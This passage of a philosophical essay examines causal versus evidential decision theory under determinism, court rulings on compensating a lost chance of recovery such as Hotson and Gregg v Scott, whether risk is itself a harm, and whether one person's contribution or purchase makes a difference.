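This is the difference between the 83 and the 80 we got earlier by multiplying the risks by the stakes. Jackson's case also shows why one has to estimate the informed person's values instead of trying to copy her choice, because she would never choose drug A.

### Bets on the past

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settle which of the 1,000 men will take the treatment and how each would respond to it. This is a problem for some decision theories, because applying them means comparing options that may already be ruled out.

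The problem is mostly for causal decision theory, which counts only what an act is likely to bring about. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is a sign of. People who visit heart specialists die of heart disease more often than people who don't, but it would be a mistake to avoid specialists in order to stay healthy. Causal decision theorists think evidential decision theorists risk making this kind of mistake.

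Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. On the evidential theory, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so you should take one. On the causal theory, you should take both, because you can no longer affect what is in the opaque box and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is there.

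McNamara describes a simple bet in which causal reasoning seems to go wrong. You win $1 if the past and the laws of nature determine that you accept the bet, and you lose $1 if they don't. If you are certain of determinism, you can be certain of winning $1 if you accept, because you know that if you accept, you were determined to.

Arif Ahmed has used bets like this against causal decision theory. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes both that she is free and that earlier causes determine everything she does. She has to choose between two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world would cause her to take Bet 2.

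| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1. This suggests she should take Bet 2. But P is about yesterday, so nothing she does now can affect it. Kment calculates the causal value of Bet 1 as 11p − 1 and of Bet 2 as 11p − 10, where p is her credence in P, so Bet 1's causal value is higher by 9 whatever p is.

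The fatalist at supper also had a table in which one row was better in both columns, but he forgot that going to the shelter affects whether you die. Suzie isn't making that mistake, since her choice has no effect on yesterday. She knows that the top left and bottom right entries can't happen.

### Bets on the laws

Ahmed's other bet is about the laws of nature. Let L be a deterministic theory that you are almost certain is true. You can take a bet that pays $1 if L is true or one that pays $1 if L is false, and you can't affect whether L is true. You should obviously bet on L.

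McNamara explains why the usual version of causal decision theory doesn't require this. Suppose L is true, and you bet on it and win. On Lewis's account, if you had bet against it, the past would have been the same until just before your choice, when a small miracle would have occurred. L is false in a world with that miracle, so you would have won that bet too. Whenever betting on L would win, betting against it would also win, so the theory can't rank betting on L higher. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, say that the theory even advises you to deny Newtonian physics however confident you are that it is true.

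Both bets rely on the same difficulty, which *Decision-making under determinism* describes. When we compare options causally, we hold fixed what we can't influence, including the past and the laws of nature. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws together determine which option we choose, so we can't hold both fixed and also suppose that we choose another.

Toby Solomon's predetermination problem shows that the difficulty arises even without strange bets or certainty about determinism. Suppose you think the past and the laws might determine you to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When you calculate the expected value of taking one box, you have to include this possibility, because your choice doesn't affect it. But you can't take only one box if you are determined to take both, so there is no outcome to value. The calculation then multiplies a probability above zero by a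 value that doesn't exist, which leaves the whole sum undefined.

A causal decision theorist could respond by always assuming that the decision she is making isn't predetermined, even if her evidence suggests it is. She could give impossible combinations a probability of zero, but this may undermine the argument for taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Or she could give them values by asking what would have happened after a small miracle, but this leads back to the wrong answers about Ahmed's bets.

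### Attempts at repair

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose leaving out impossible outcomes when working out what an option is worth. Their example is Simone, who can bet on a proposition H about the past. If she bets, she wins a car if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that H is true, but she knows that H, together with the laws of nature, determines that she won't bet. Since H is probably true, it may be true that she would win the car if she bet. Sandgren and Williamson say that this is irrelevant, because she could win only by breaking the laws of nature. Without that outcome, betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. Leaving out the impossible outcomes in Suzie's table gives −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2.

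Sandgren and Williamson don't settle how sure someone must be that an outcome would break the laws before crossing it out. They consider requiring certainty, a high enough credence, or knowledge. They also leave open whether someone should cross out surviving tomorrow's battle if an oracle has told him that he will die in it. In his reply, *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2022), Solomon accepts that their theory handles Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it still supports taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

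Kment objects with a bet that also involves a coin. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and you are certain that determinism is true. Raising it wins $1 if the coin landed heads or if you were determined to keep your arm down. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and you were determined to keep it down. If you raise your arm, you can only win through heads, so your probability of winning is 40%. If you keep it down, you win if the coin landed tails, so your probability of winning is 60%. But winning and losing are both compatible with the laws whichever you do, so Sandgren and Williamson can't rule out either result, and their theory wrongly favors raising your arm.

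Kment's own rule is to evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with everything your decision doesn't affect. When Suzie considers Bet 1, she should assume that the past and the laws allow her to take it, which means that P is false, so she expects to lose $1. The rule gives the same values as evidential decision theory if you are certain that such facts determine your choice, and the same values as causal decision theory if you are certain that they don't. If you are uncertain, it averages the two, weighted by how likely you think it is that your choice is determined.

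Kment's rule can value your options very differently depending on whether your choice is determined or only almost determined. Suppose you face Newcomb's problem and initially think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that the past gives one of your options a chance of 0.9999 but doesn't determine your choice, the rule makes taking one box worth $500,000 and taking both worth $501,000. If you become certain that the past does determine your choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is reasonable because what you assume when you evaluate each option has changed. As long as your choice isn't determined, assuming that you could take one box gives you no evidence about the prediction. Once you are certain that it is determined, assuming that you could take one box amounts to assuming that you will, which is evidence about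 the prediction.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that no theory of a very general kind can handle every such case as causal decision theorists would like. On these theories, you suppose that you take an option and then work out its expected value, as you usually do in both causal and evidential decision theory. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. In the first of Elga's two problems, you bet on D by raising your hand and against D by keeping it down. In the second, you get a large prize if H is true, where H is the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that you raise your hand. You also get a small bonus for keeping your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the distant past in place of the predictor, so a causal decision theorist should keep her hand down.

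If you raise your hand, D can't be true while H is false. If you keep it down, D and H can't both be true. That leaves three possibilities for each option, with these probabilities:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | impossible | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | impossible | d | e | f |

The theory favors betting on D only if a > d + f, since these are the probabilities of winning each way. It favors keeping your hand down, however large the prize and however small the bonus, only if a + b ≤ d, since otherwise a large enough prize would outweigh the bonus. The theory can't do both, because if a + b ≤ d, then a is at most d and so can't be greater than d + f.

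Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that it counts against causal decision theory. The proof uses the same probabilities for both problems, and she argues that people's probabilities can change as they deliberate. Suppose someone who usually stays in Hoboken can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left them $10 in Hoboken if he expected them to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected them to go. They start out 75% confident that he expected them to stay, so the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75. As they lean towards staying, they become more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look even better.

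In a second problem, another predictor has paid $20 into her account if the predictor expected her to stay in Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Here she should go to Secaucus, and as she sets off she becomes more confident that the predictor expected her to go. She began both problems with the same probabilities but ended with different ones. Fusco thinks someone facing Elga's two problems could do the same, treating the laws of nature as the predictor.

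McNamara looks for the mistake in the "if" sentences. Suppose Fred was standing at the edge of a roof and then stepped back. We can say that if he had jumped, he would have died. But someone who knows that Fred isn't suicidal can say that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Each remark is right in its context, because only the first holds the past fixed. McNamara argues that the classic version of causal decision theory doesn't account enough for this variation between contexts, and develops a version that does and that gives the intuitive answers to Ahmed's bets.

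### What this means for ordinary precautions

James Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel have argued that Suzie isn't making a real decision. Sobel's version of this argument seems to prove too much, as Sandgren and Williamson point out, because it would mean that a determinist never makes any decisions. Joyce avoids this problem by considering how we describe the possibilities. When we decide whether to take an umbrella, we can list the possibilities as rain and no rain. We don't need to include whether the laws determine that we take the umbrella, because we only care about getting wet. Suzie can't leave this out, because her winnings depend on what the past determines her to do.

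The heart patient can also leave the past out of his table. Suppose he puts it in anyway. In the top row of the earlier table, 5% of men are saved, 15% are doomed and 80% are safe. Suppose that these proportions are the same among men who are determined to take the treatment and men who are determined to refuse it. The theories then agree:

- Sandgren and Williamson would cross nothing out, because he doesn't know of any particular outcome that it would break the laws. Taking the treatment is worth 83 and refusing it is worth 80.
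- On Kment's rule, he assumes that the past allows him to take the treatment, and then that it allows him to refuse. Neither assumption changes the probability that he is one of the saved, so the values are again 83 and 80.
- On Fusco's approach, he may become surer that he was determined to take the treatment as he makes up his mind to take it. But this tells him nothing about his heart, so the values don't move.

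The puzzles can reach further than bets on physics if a person's choice is a sign of how ill he is. Suppose half the men are determined to take the treatment and half to refuse it, and that some hidden feature of the disease also makes men inclined to accept treatment. The risks of death might then be:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Determined to take it | 26% | 21% |
| Determined to refuse it | 14% | 9% |

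The treatment lowers the risk by five points for both kinds of men, and the average risk is still 20% without it and 15% with it. On causal decision theory, and on Sandgren and Williamson's version of it, taking the treatment is still worth 83 and refusing it 80. But if the man is certain that his choice is determined, Kment's rule agrees with evidential decision theory. Taking the treatment is worth 79 − 2 = 77 and refusing it is worth 86, so under the rule he should refuse. If he became certain that his choice wasn't determined, under the same rule he should accept. This counts against the rule, because it is hard to believe that advice about a heart drug should depend on his opinion about determinism.

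A defender of the rule can answer that real patients are rarely in this position. A man who notices that he badly wants the treatment already has the bad news about his heart, and he learns nothing more by deciding to take the treatment. His risk is then 26% without it and 21% with it. With side effects counted, taking it is worth 77 and refusing it is worth 74, so he should take it according to all the theories.

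## Is a lowered chance a benefit if the harm happens anyway?

Suppose the heart patient's treatment lowers his risk of dying within the year from 20% to 15%, but he dies that year anyway. All he got from it in the end was the side effects, and his sister might say it did him no good. Or was the lower risk itself valuable to him while he was alive?

Judges have faced the reverse question of whether lowering a patient's chance of recovery is itself a harm. In these cases, a doctor carelessly misses a disease, which lowers the patient's chance of recovery, and the patient doesn't recover, though he might not have recovered with good care either. If a chance of recovery is worth something in itself, the doctor has harmed him and should perhaps compensate him. But the doctor may not have harmed him if a chance is worth something only because of the recoveries it leads to.

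### The boy who fell out of a tree

Stephen Hotson was thirteen when he fell twelve feet from a tree and fractured his hip. The hospital missed the fracture and sent him home. Five days later he returned in severe pain, and an X-ray revealed the fracture. The joint had lost its blood supply, which left him with a permanent disability. According to the medical evidence, there was a 75% chance that this would have happened even with prompt treatment. The trial judge in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987) awarded him £11,500 for losing the other 25%, his chance of avoiding the disability. This was a quarter of the damages for the whole injury.

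The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the award away. Its judgments in a later case, *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), explain why. Whether the fall had left enough blood vessels intact to keep the joint alive was a question about the past, and English civil courts treat a past event as certain if it is more likely than not. It was 75% likely that too few vessels had survived, so the judges took it as a fact that the hip was beyond saving before Stephen reached the hospital. Under this reasoning, the loss of a chance might still merit compensation, but Stephen had no chance of recovery left to lose when he arrived.

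Suppose 1,000 boys like Stephen go to hospitals that all make the same mistake. About 250 of them lose a joint that prompt treatment would have saved, and under this rule none of them gets anything. Under the trial judge's approach, each boy gets £11,500. That is the wrong amount for each boy, since about 750 were owed nothing and about 250 were owed £46,000, but the total of £11.5 million is about what the hospitals' mistakes cost.

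### The lump under Mr Gregg's arm

In November 1994, Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his arm. Dr Scott told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was a cancer of the lymph system, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months, during which the cancer spread towards his chest. Most of the judges who heard the case took the evidence to show that the delay had cut his chance of a cure, meaning ten years' survival without the disease, from 42% to 25%. Since 42% is less than half, the trial judge held that Mr Gregg would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, and dismissed his claim. The House of Lords agreed by three votes to two.

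Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, relied on determinism. "Everything has a determinate cause, even if we do not know what it is," he wrote. The course of Mr Gregg's cancer may have been inherent in his genes when he first saw the doctor, just as Stephen's fall had already determined what would happen to his hip. We lack knowledge of the cause, and courts deal with that by requiring the person who sues to prove his case.

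This doesn't follow from determinism alone. If everything has a determinate cause, prompt treatment would have cured Mr Gregg or it wouldn't have, and nobody knows which. A court could respond to that ignorance by awarding him nothing, or by awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the delay prevented his cure. Hoffmann himself described a case in which the same court had made an exception. A single asbestos fibre had probably caused a worker's cancer, and he couldn't prove which of his employers it had come from. The judges accepted that one particular fibre had caused the cancer, but they still held employers liable for increasing the risk.

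Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought the two patients were in different positions. Whether prompt treatment would have worked for Stephen depended on whether he had enough blood vessels, which was a question of past fact. Doctors knew of no such fact that would settle the question for Mr Gregg. Even with a full description of his cancer as it was in 1994, they could give only percentages. Lady Hale, who voted with the majority, compared Stephen to someone calling a coin that has already landed. In other cases, she said, the coin is still in the air when the doctor whips it away.

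A determinist will reply to this comparison that the way a coin is spinning already settles how it will land. If so, the only difference between the two patients may be that doctors know what to look for in a hip. That seems a poor reason to compensate one and not the other, as Hoffmann pointed out. Stephen couldn't prove how many vessels he had because the hospital had failed to examine him.

Nicholls also complained about the 50% threshold, under which a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can get compensation, while one whose chance falls from 40% to nothing gets none. The arithmetic is even less favorable to the rule than he suggested. Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind, and careless treatment never saves anyone whom proper treatment would not have saved. Carelessness then accounts for 200 of the 600 patients who don't recover in the first group, and 400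 of the 1,000 in the second. The patients who can get compensation are therefore less likely to have been harmed by carelessness than those who get none.

| Chance of recovery | Fail to recover after careless treatment | Would have recovered with good care | Probability that carelessness was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 60% to 40% | 600 | 200 | 33% |
| Falls from 40% to 0% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

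The patient who can get compensation is the one whose doctor is less likely to have caused the bad outcome.

### What was the 42% a chance of?

Lord Phillips, the third judge in the majority, thought it was a mistake to compare 42% with 25%. The 42% came from a model of 100 patients with this type of cancer, made by Mr Gregg's expert, Professor Goldstone. In the model, chemotherapy puts 55 patients into complete remission, and further treatment brings another 4 into complete remission. Of these 59 patients, 35 never relapse, 6 relapse once and then recover for good, and 1 survives after relapsing twice, for a total of 42 survivors.

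The 25% was Goldstone's estimate, made at the trial, of Mr Gregg's chance of surviving another five years. By then Mr Gregg had gone into remission, relapsed, responded to treatment and perhaps relapsed again. Much of that might have happened without any delay, so subtracting 25 from 42 doesn't give the effect of the delay. When Goldstone addressed the delay directly, using the limited data on this rare form of the disease, he estimated that it had lowered the chance from roughly 30% to 10%.

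By the time the House of Lords heard the appeal, Mr Gregg had lived another three years without a relapse. Phillips thought that he would probably be cured, and that the delay had made the cure more painful without preventing it. So Mr Gregg was asking for compensation for a lower chance of something he now seemed likely to get. If a chance of being cured is valuable in itself, he still lost something, because the delay reduced his chance however things turned out. But it would be odd to compensate him for losing a cure if he had in fact been cured.

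### Courts that pay for the chance

In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of surviving lung cancer for five years from 39% to 25%. He died, and the Supreme Court of Washington let his widow's claim go ahead, though the judges gave two different reasons. Justice Dore would have let a jury find that the delay caused the death, even though the man would probably have died anyway. Justice Pearson, writing for more judges than Dore, held that the injury was the loss of the chance.

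Chief Justice Marshall, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), took the second route for Massachusetts. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of stomach trouble for years, and his doctor knew he was at high risk of stomach cancer but didn't order the tests that would have found it. Matsuyama died in 1999. The jury decided his chance of survival was 37.5% when the doctor was first negligent, valued his family's full loss at $875,000, and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125.

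The defendants objected that this let the family win without proving that the doctor had caused anything. Marshall answered that the family still had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor's negligence caused an injury, but that the injury was the reduced chance of survival. She called loss of chance a theory of injury, not of causation, and said that a probability of survival "is part of the patient's condition". The English judges took the opposite view of Stephen Hotson's 25% chance, which they treated as a measure of ignorance.

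Marshall also gave two reasons that don't depend on what a chance is. The first is that if doctors never have to pay when a patient's chance was already below half, the threat of being sued gives them no reason to take care with the very ill. The second is that it is unfair to make a patient prove what would have happened with good treatment when the doctor's negligence prevented anyone from finding out. Hale had already answered the first by saying that doctors mostly take care because they want to help their patients, and that the purpose of these lawsuits is compensation.

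Her main worry was how the two kinds of claim could coexist. *Loss of Chance*, a template of instructions for Massachusetts juries, tells jurors to consider the lost chance only if they have decided that the doctor was negligent but didn't cause the death, so nobody can win both claims. But doctors as a group still pay too much. If negligence destroys a 60% chance of survival for each of 1,000 patients, all 1,000 families can claim in full, although good care would have saved only 600 patients. If it destroys a 40% chance, the 1,000 families each get 40% of full damages, which is the right total.

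Marshall's formula also awards too little if the award is meant to reflect the probability that negligence caused the death. In her example, the full loss is $600,000 and the doctor's negligence lowers the chance of survival from 45% to 15%, so the family gets 30% of $600,000, which is $180,000. Suppose 1,000 such patients are treated carelessly, and assume again that no one survives because of the carelessness. Then 850 die, and good care would have saved 300 of them. The probability that negligence caused any one of these deaths is 300/850, or about 35%, so the award should be about $212,000.

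The 30% would be right if the doctors paid all 1,000 patients, including the 150 who lived. If the reduced chance is itself the injury, the survivors should be paid too, because their chances fell by just as much. The court didn't decide whether a patient who had not died could claim. Someone who thinks survivors should get nothing probably cares about the deaths and is using the percentages to estimate who caused them.

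### Is being put at risk a harm?

Philosophers have argued about whether greater risk alone can make a person worse off. Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, denied that it can in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). He thought that in a deterministic world, a risk is how often harm occurs in some class of similar cases, and that moving a person from one class to another does not in itself damage his interests. On this view, if too few blood vessels in the boy's hip survived the fall, the hospital's delay did him no harm. If enough survived, the delay harmed him seriously by causing the loss of his hip. He did not suffer the loss of a 25% chance as a separate harm in either case.

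Perry's argument looks like the fatalist's in the air raid, which also took the two possible outcomes one at a time. But Perry's conclusion is about what the boy actually lost, which doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so arguing by cases is safe. Arguing this way that the hospital had no reason to hurry would be unsafe, because that does depend on what the staff knew.

Claire Finkelstein defends the opposite view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). She argues that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm, separate from any harm that occurs if things go badly, because having a good chance of avoiding injury is part of a person's welfare. Suppose an intruder spins the cylinder of a revolver holding one bullet, points it at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and he leaves. Many people feel that he has harmed her.

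If she finds out, she will be frightened and may have trouble sleeping, and these are certainly harms. But they come from learning about the risk. To test Finkelstein's view, we have to suppose that she never finds out. The intruder still obviously did something terribly wrong, but it is much less clear that her life went any worse.

Treating safety as good in itself can also count the same benefit twice. The five-point reduction in risk was worth 5 to the heart patient, so he would have been wrong to accept side effects that were a loss of 7 to him. Suppose we say that safety is good in itself and add half a unit for each percentage point. The treatment is then worth 7.5, and he should accept the side effects. But he has already told us how he weighs side effects against dying. Unless he cares about risk apart from what it might lead to, the extra 2.5 represents something he doesn't value.

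John Oberdiek instead argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that someone who puts you at risk takes away safe options and so leaves you less free to plan your life. If I hide a trap on one of the paths through a wood, that path is no longer safe for you, even if you happen to take another. He could say that Dr Scott took away Mr Gregg's best option, which was prompt treatment.

This view explains better than Finkelstein's why it matters that somebody else created the risk. It is harder to apply when the risk exists only relative to what people know. If the spring in my trap has rusted through, the path was safe all along, though nobody could have been confident of that. Similarly, if prompt treatment would have failed, Mr Gregg lost an option that would not have helped him.

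In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021), Thomas Rowe considers three recent defenses of the idea that risk is a harm and rejects them all for the same reason. He argues that something harms a person only if it interferes with their interests, which a risk in itself can't do. If the risk is a degree of belief, it is a fact about somebody's evidence. If it is an objective probability, it doesn't affect the person unless the harm occurs or they learn of the danger.

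Perry and Rowe seem to be right about the sleeping woman, at least if the world is deterministic. If it isn't, there may be no fact about whether good care would have saved a particular patient, and then Perry can't divide the cases as he does. The patient's reduced chance of survival might be the only loss we can attribute to the doctor.

None of this makes precautions less worthwhile, since the treatment is worth 5 even to someone who cares only about whether people live or die. The dispute is about what we should say and who should pay once the outcome is known.

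### Counting the harm without finding the victims

Sander Greenland and James Robins explained in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988) why courts and patients usually can't learn from health statistics who was actually harmed or saved. They distinguish excess cases, the additional cases that occur by a certain time among exposed people, from cases the exposure helped to cause. The second group can be much larger, because an exposure can bring forward a death that would have happened later in the same period.

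Imagine four workers at a dusty factory who would have died at 50, 60, 70 and 80 if the air had been clean. With the dust, the four deaths come at 40, 50, 60 and 70. Here are two ways in which that could happen:

| | Death in clean air | Death if dust harms everyone | Death if dust harms only Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Bob | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Cal | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Dan | 80 | 70 | 40 |

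In both cases, a statistician comparing this factory with a clean one sees the same four ages at death. By the age of 75, there are four deaths instead of three, or one excess death. But the dust hastened four deaths in the first case and only one in the second. A court that divided one excess death by four would conclude that each death had a 25% probability of being due to the dust and reject all four families' claims, which in the first case would be wrong for every family.

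It is easier to work out how many years of life were lost than to identify which workers lost them. In both cases, the dust shortened these workers' lives by a total of forty years, and cleaning the air would have prevented that loss.

House of Lords judges similarly noticed that Mr Gregg's lawyers had asked only whether he would survive for ten years, which ignores the difference between dying after two years and dying after nine. Hale suggested that the delay might have shortened the life expectancy of a typical patient like him, and that he could perhaps have made a modest claim for the lost years. Nobody had explored this at the trial.

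In *Strategy of Prevention* (1981), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose estimated that if men of average risk ate in a way that lowered their cholesterol by 10% throughout adult life up to age 55, about one in fifty would avoid a heart attack. The other forty-nine would eat differently every day for decades and perhaps get nothing for it. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure that does a great deal of good for a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

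A measure often prevents many cases of a disease while lowering each person's risk only slightly, because most cases come from the many people at low risk. Suppose a million people have a 1% risk and 50,000 have a 10% risk. The first group has 10,000 cases and the second has 5,000. A measure that cuts everyone's risk by a tenth prevents 1,000 cases in the first group and 500 in the second, but each person's risk in the first group falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

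The difficulty here is practical rather than logical. Rose remarked that preventive medicine has few grateful patients, because its successes are things that don't happen. Nobody can tell a man whose diet spared him a heart attack at 52 from the men who were never going to have one.

### Credit after the event

The sister may be right that the treatment did her brother no good, since it didn't save him. But it doesn't follow that he shouldn't have taken it, because that depends on what he and his doctor knew when he decided. If the outcome settled the matter, it would also have been sensible to send Mr Gregg home with a cancerous lump, as long as he was eventually cured.

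Similarly, if the brother takes the drug and survives, he probably would have survived without it. If the drug never kills anyone, 850 of every 1,000 men who take it survive, 50 of them because of it. The probability that he owes his life to the drug is therefore 50/850, or about 6%.

Suppose a careless doctor never offers him the drug, and he dies. The drug would have prevented 50 of the 200 deaths among 1,000 untreated men, so there is a 25% probability that it would have saved him, and therefore that the doctor's carelessness killed him. The figure for Stephen Hotson's hip was also 25%. Before the event, the carelessness raised the man's risk of death by five percentage points. Both figures are correct, because the five points is a share of all 1,000 untreated men and the 25% is a share of the 200 who died.

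Even the 25% holds only if the drug is never fatal. The two risks would be the same if the drug saved 200 men and killed 150 others, but then every man who died untreated would have lived with it. So a judge who knew only the risks couldn't say whether the doctor probably caused the death.

A hospital that gives the drug to thousands of men can compare their death rate with that of similar untreated men. It can then fairly claim to have prevented about 50 deaths per thousand, even if it can't name anyone it saved. Nobody can make that comparison for something that happens only once. If a town strengthens its dam and the dam holds through a wet winter, engineers can examine how high the water rose and how much the old wall could bear, and may find that the old wall would have failed or that it would have held easily. If the records are too poor to tell, nobody can say whether the work saved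 the town, but it may still have been well worth paying for.

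## Does one person's contribution count when many others shape the outcome?

A river is rising towards a town, and a thousand residents are building a wall of sandbags on the bank. Each can add about ten bags. One of them, Maria, wonders whether to go home. If the river rises far above the wall, her ten bags won't save the town, and if it stays far below, the town won't need them. She concludes there is no point in staying.

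Maria agrees that the town would be lost if everybody went home, so she is not a fatalist about the flood. She claims only that the outcome will be the same whatever *she* does, which philosophers call the inefficacy argument. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives other examples. Thousands of factories release a toxin so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any single chimney. Several dozen villagers each take one extra fish from a lake, and the stock collapses. Each factory owner and each villager can say that one molecule or one fish made no difference.

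### Parfit's five mistakes

In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that it is a mistake to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves, to consider only the effects of single acts and not the combined effects of sets of acts, to ignore small chances, to ignore small effects on large numbers of people, or to ignore effects too small for anyone to perceive.

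Maria makes some of these mistakes, but the first is made by people who try to answer her. A neighbor might tell her that if the town survives, a thousandth of the credit is hers. Parfit shows why this reasoning fails with an example in which a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own, and a fifth person would take your place on the platform. If the four rescuers split the credit equally, each gets credit for 25 lives, so you should join them rather than save the ten. But then the ten people die, and the miners are no better off because they would have been saved without you.

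Equal shares can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is still 25, which suggests that you should leave. If you do, a hundred miners die. In both cases the right method is to compare the full outcome if you join with the full outcome if you don't.

### One purchase in twenty-five

Maria can accept this and say that she has made the comparison, and that the town's fate is the same either way. Kagan answers that she doesn't know that. He works through the example of a butcher who sells chickens from factory farms. The butcher takes no notice of any one sale, but whenever he has sold 25 chickens he orders another 25. A customer has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens:

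1/25 × 25 = 1

The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised and killed, just as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale. The same is true for any order size, not just 25. If he orders T chickens after every T sales, each purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order of T chickens, so the expected effect is 1/T × T = 1.

Kagan points out that customers other than the 25th can make a difference. Suppose the butcher sells exactly 50 chickens today and so orders two crates. All fifty customers made a difference, because with 49 sales he would have ordered only one crate. If he had sold 67, nobody would have made a difference, not even the 50th customer, who set off the second order. If she had stayed at home, the next customer would have set it off instead, and with 66 sales the butcher would still have ordered two crates. A customer therefore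 makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and the chance of that is again 1 in 25 for a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales.

Maria can do the same calculation. Suppose the 10,000 bags make a wall 100 centimetres high, so her ten add one millimetre. Suppose also that the river is equally likely to peak at any height between 50 and 150 centimetres. The chance that it peaks within the millimetre she adds is 1 in 1,000. If a flood would destroy 1,000 homes, her bags save one home in expectation. That is worth an evening's work, even though she will almost certainly make no difference.

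Kagan also describes a customer whose choice really doesn't matter. The New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phone him and prove that the butcher orders in 25s and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. If he buys one too, the total is 67 and the butcher's order stays the same. Kagan accepts that the purchase then has no bad effect through that order. Similarly, if engineers could tell Maria that the river will certainly peak at 30 centimetres, she could go home. Without such information, the outcome only looks fixed, because she can't see how close the water will come to the top.

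### The T-shirts in the basement

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people often know more than Kagan allows. In his example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. They cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and his neighbor burns the unsold shirts. If Richard sold more than 18,000 one month, he would print 25,000 the next.

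Crossing the threshold of 18,000 sales would add 5,000 shirts, so a purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it to add one shirt on average. But sales have never come near 18,000. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with about 5% of months outside the usual range, the probability that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt this month is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of a purchase is then less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

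Budolfson thinks meat is more like Richard's shirts than Kagan's crates. Supermarkets send unsold meat to be made into dog food, wholesalers keep some slack in their lockers, and ranchers often raise as many cattle as they can afford to, whatever the price. He argues that if each stage reliably has some buffer, it will almost certainly absorb one customer's purchase. He concludes that the purchase's expected effect is much closer to zero animals than to one.

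Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree that Kagan's rule can't be true of every threshold, but they deny that chickens are like Richard's shirts. They start from an economic estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, because the higher price would lead some other customers to buy fewer. The expected effects of those million purchases must add up to about 760,000 chickens. If the first purchase has an expected effect near zero, some of the others must have an expected effect above 0.76.

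Most customers have no reason to think their purchase is one of those that hardly count. If shoppers bought a million extra chickens in a week, each supermarket would sell fewer than three more on average, and the average supermarket already sells more than a thousand. It would be strange if your purchase hardly mattered now but would matter a great deal if the store sold three more. A worker who knows exactly how her store orders chickens might have reason to think her purchase is special.

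Their second argument allows for buffers as large as you like. Nobody knows how many chickens Americans will buy this year to within a million. Suppose your forecast is a bell curve around 9.6 billion with a standard deviation of 10 million. No range a million wide then has more than about a 4% chance of containing the total, so you can't be confident of being in the middle of a buffer that size. Isaacs and colleagues use this to calculate a minimum for the expected effect of one purchase:

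0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens

The 2 comes from their assumption that a million extra purchases would never add more than two million chickens.

They also separate waste from insensitivity to demand, which are easy to confuse in Richard's case. A store might throw away a thousand chickens a month because it always orders a thousand more than it expects to sell. If it expects to sell one more, it orders one more, so each purchase matters as much as it would at a store with no waste. Richard's customers have no effect because he prints 20,000 shirts whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000, not because he burns the leftovers.

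I would be a mistake to carry the 0.68 over to other products.

Whether one person's purchase of chicken makes a difference depends on evidence about chickens in the United States. If a government bought all the surplus meat and destroyed it, even millions of purchases might have no effect on farms. Budolfson is right that nobody can work out the effect of a purchase without knowing how the supply chain responds. Finding out requires looking at how production responds to large changes in demand and then asking whether one's own purchase is unusual, not just imagining one chicken getting lost in a warehouse.

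### Helping without making a difference

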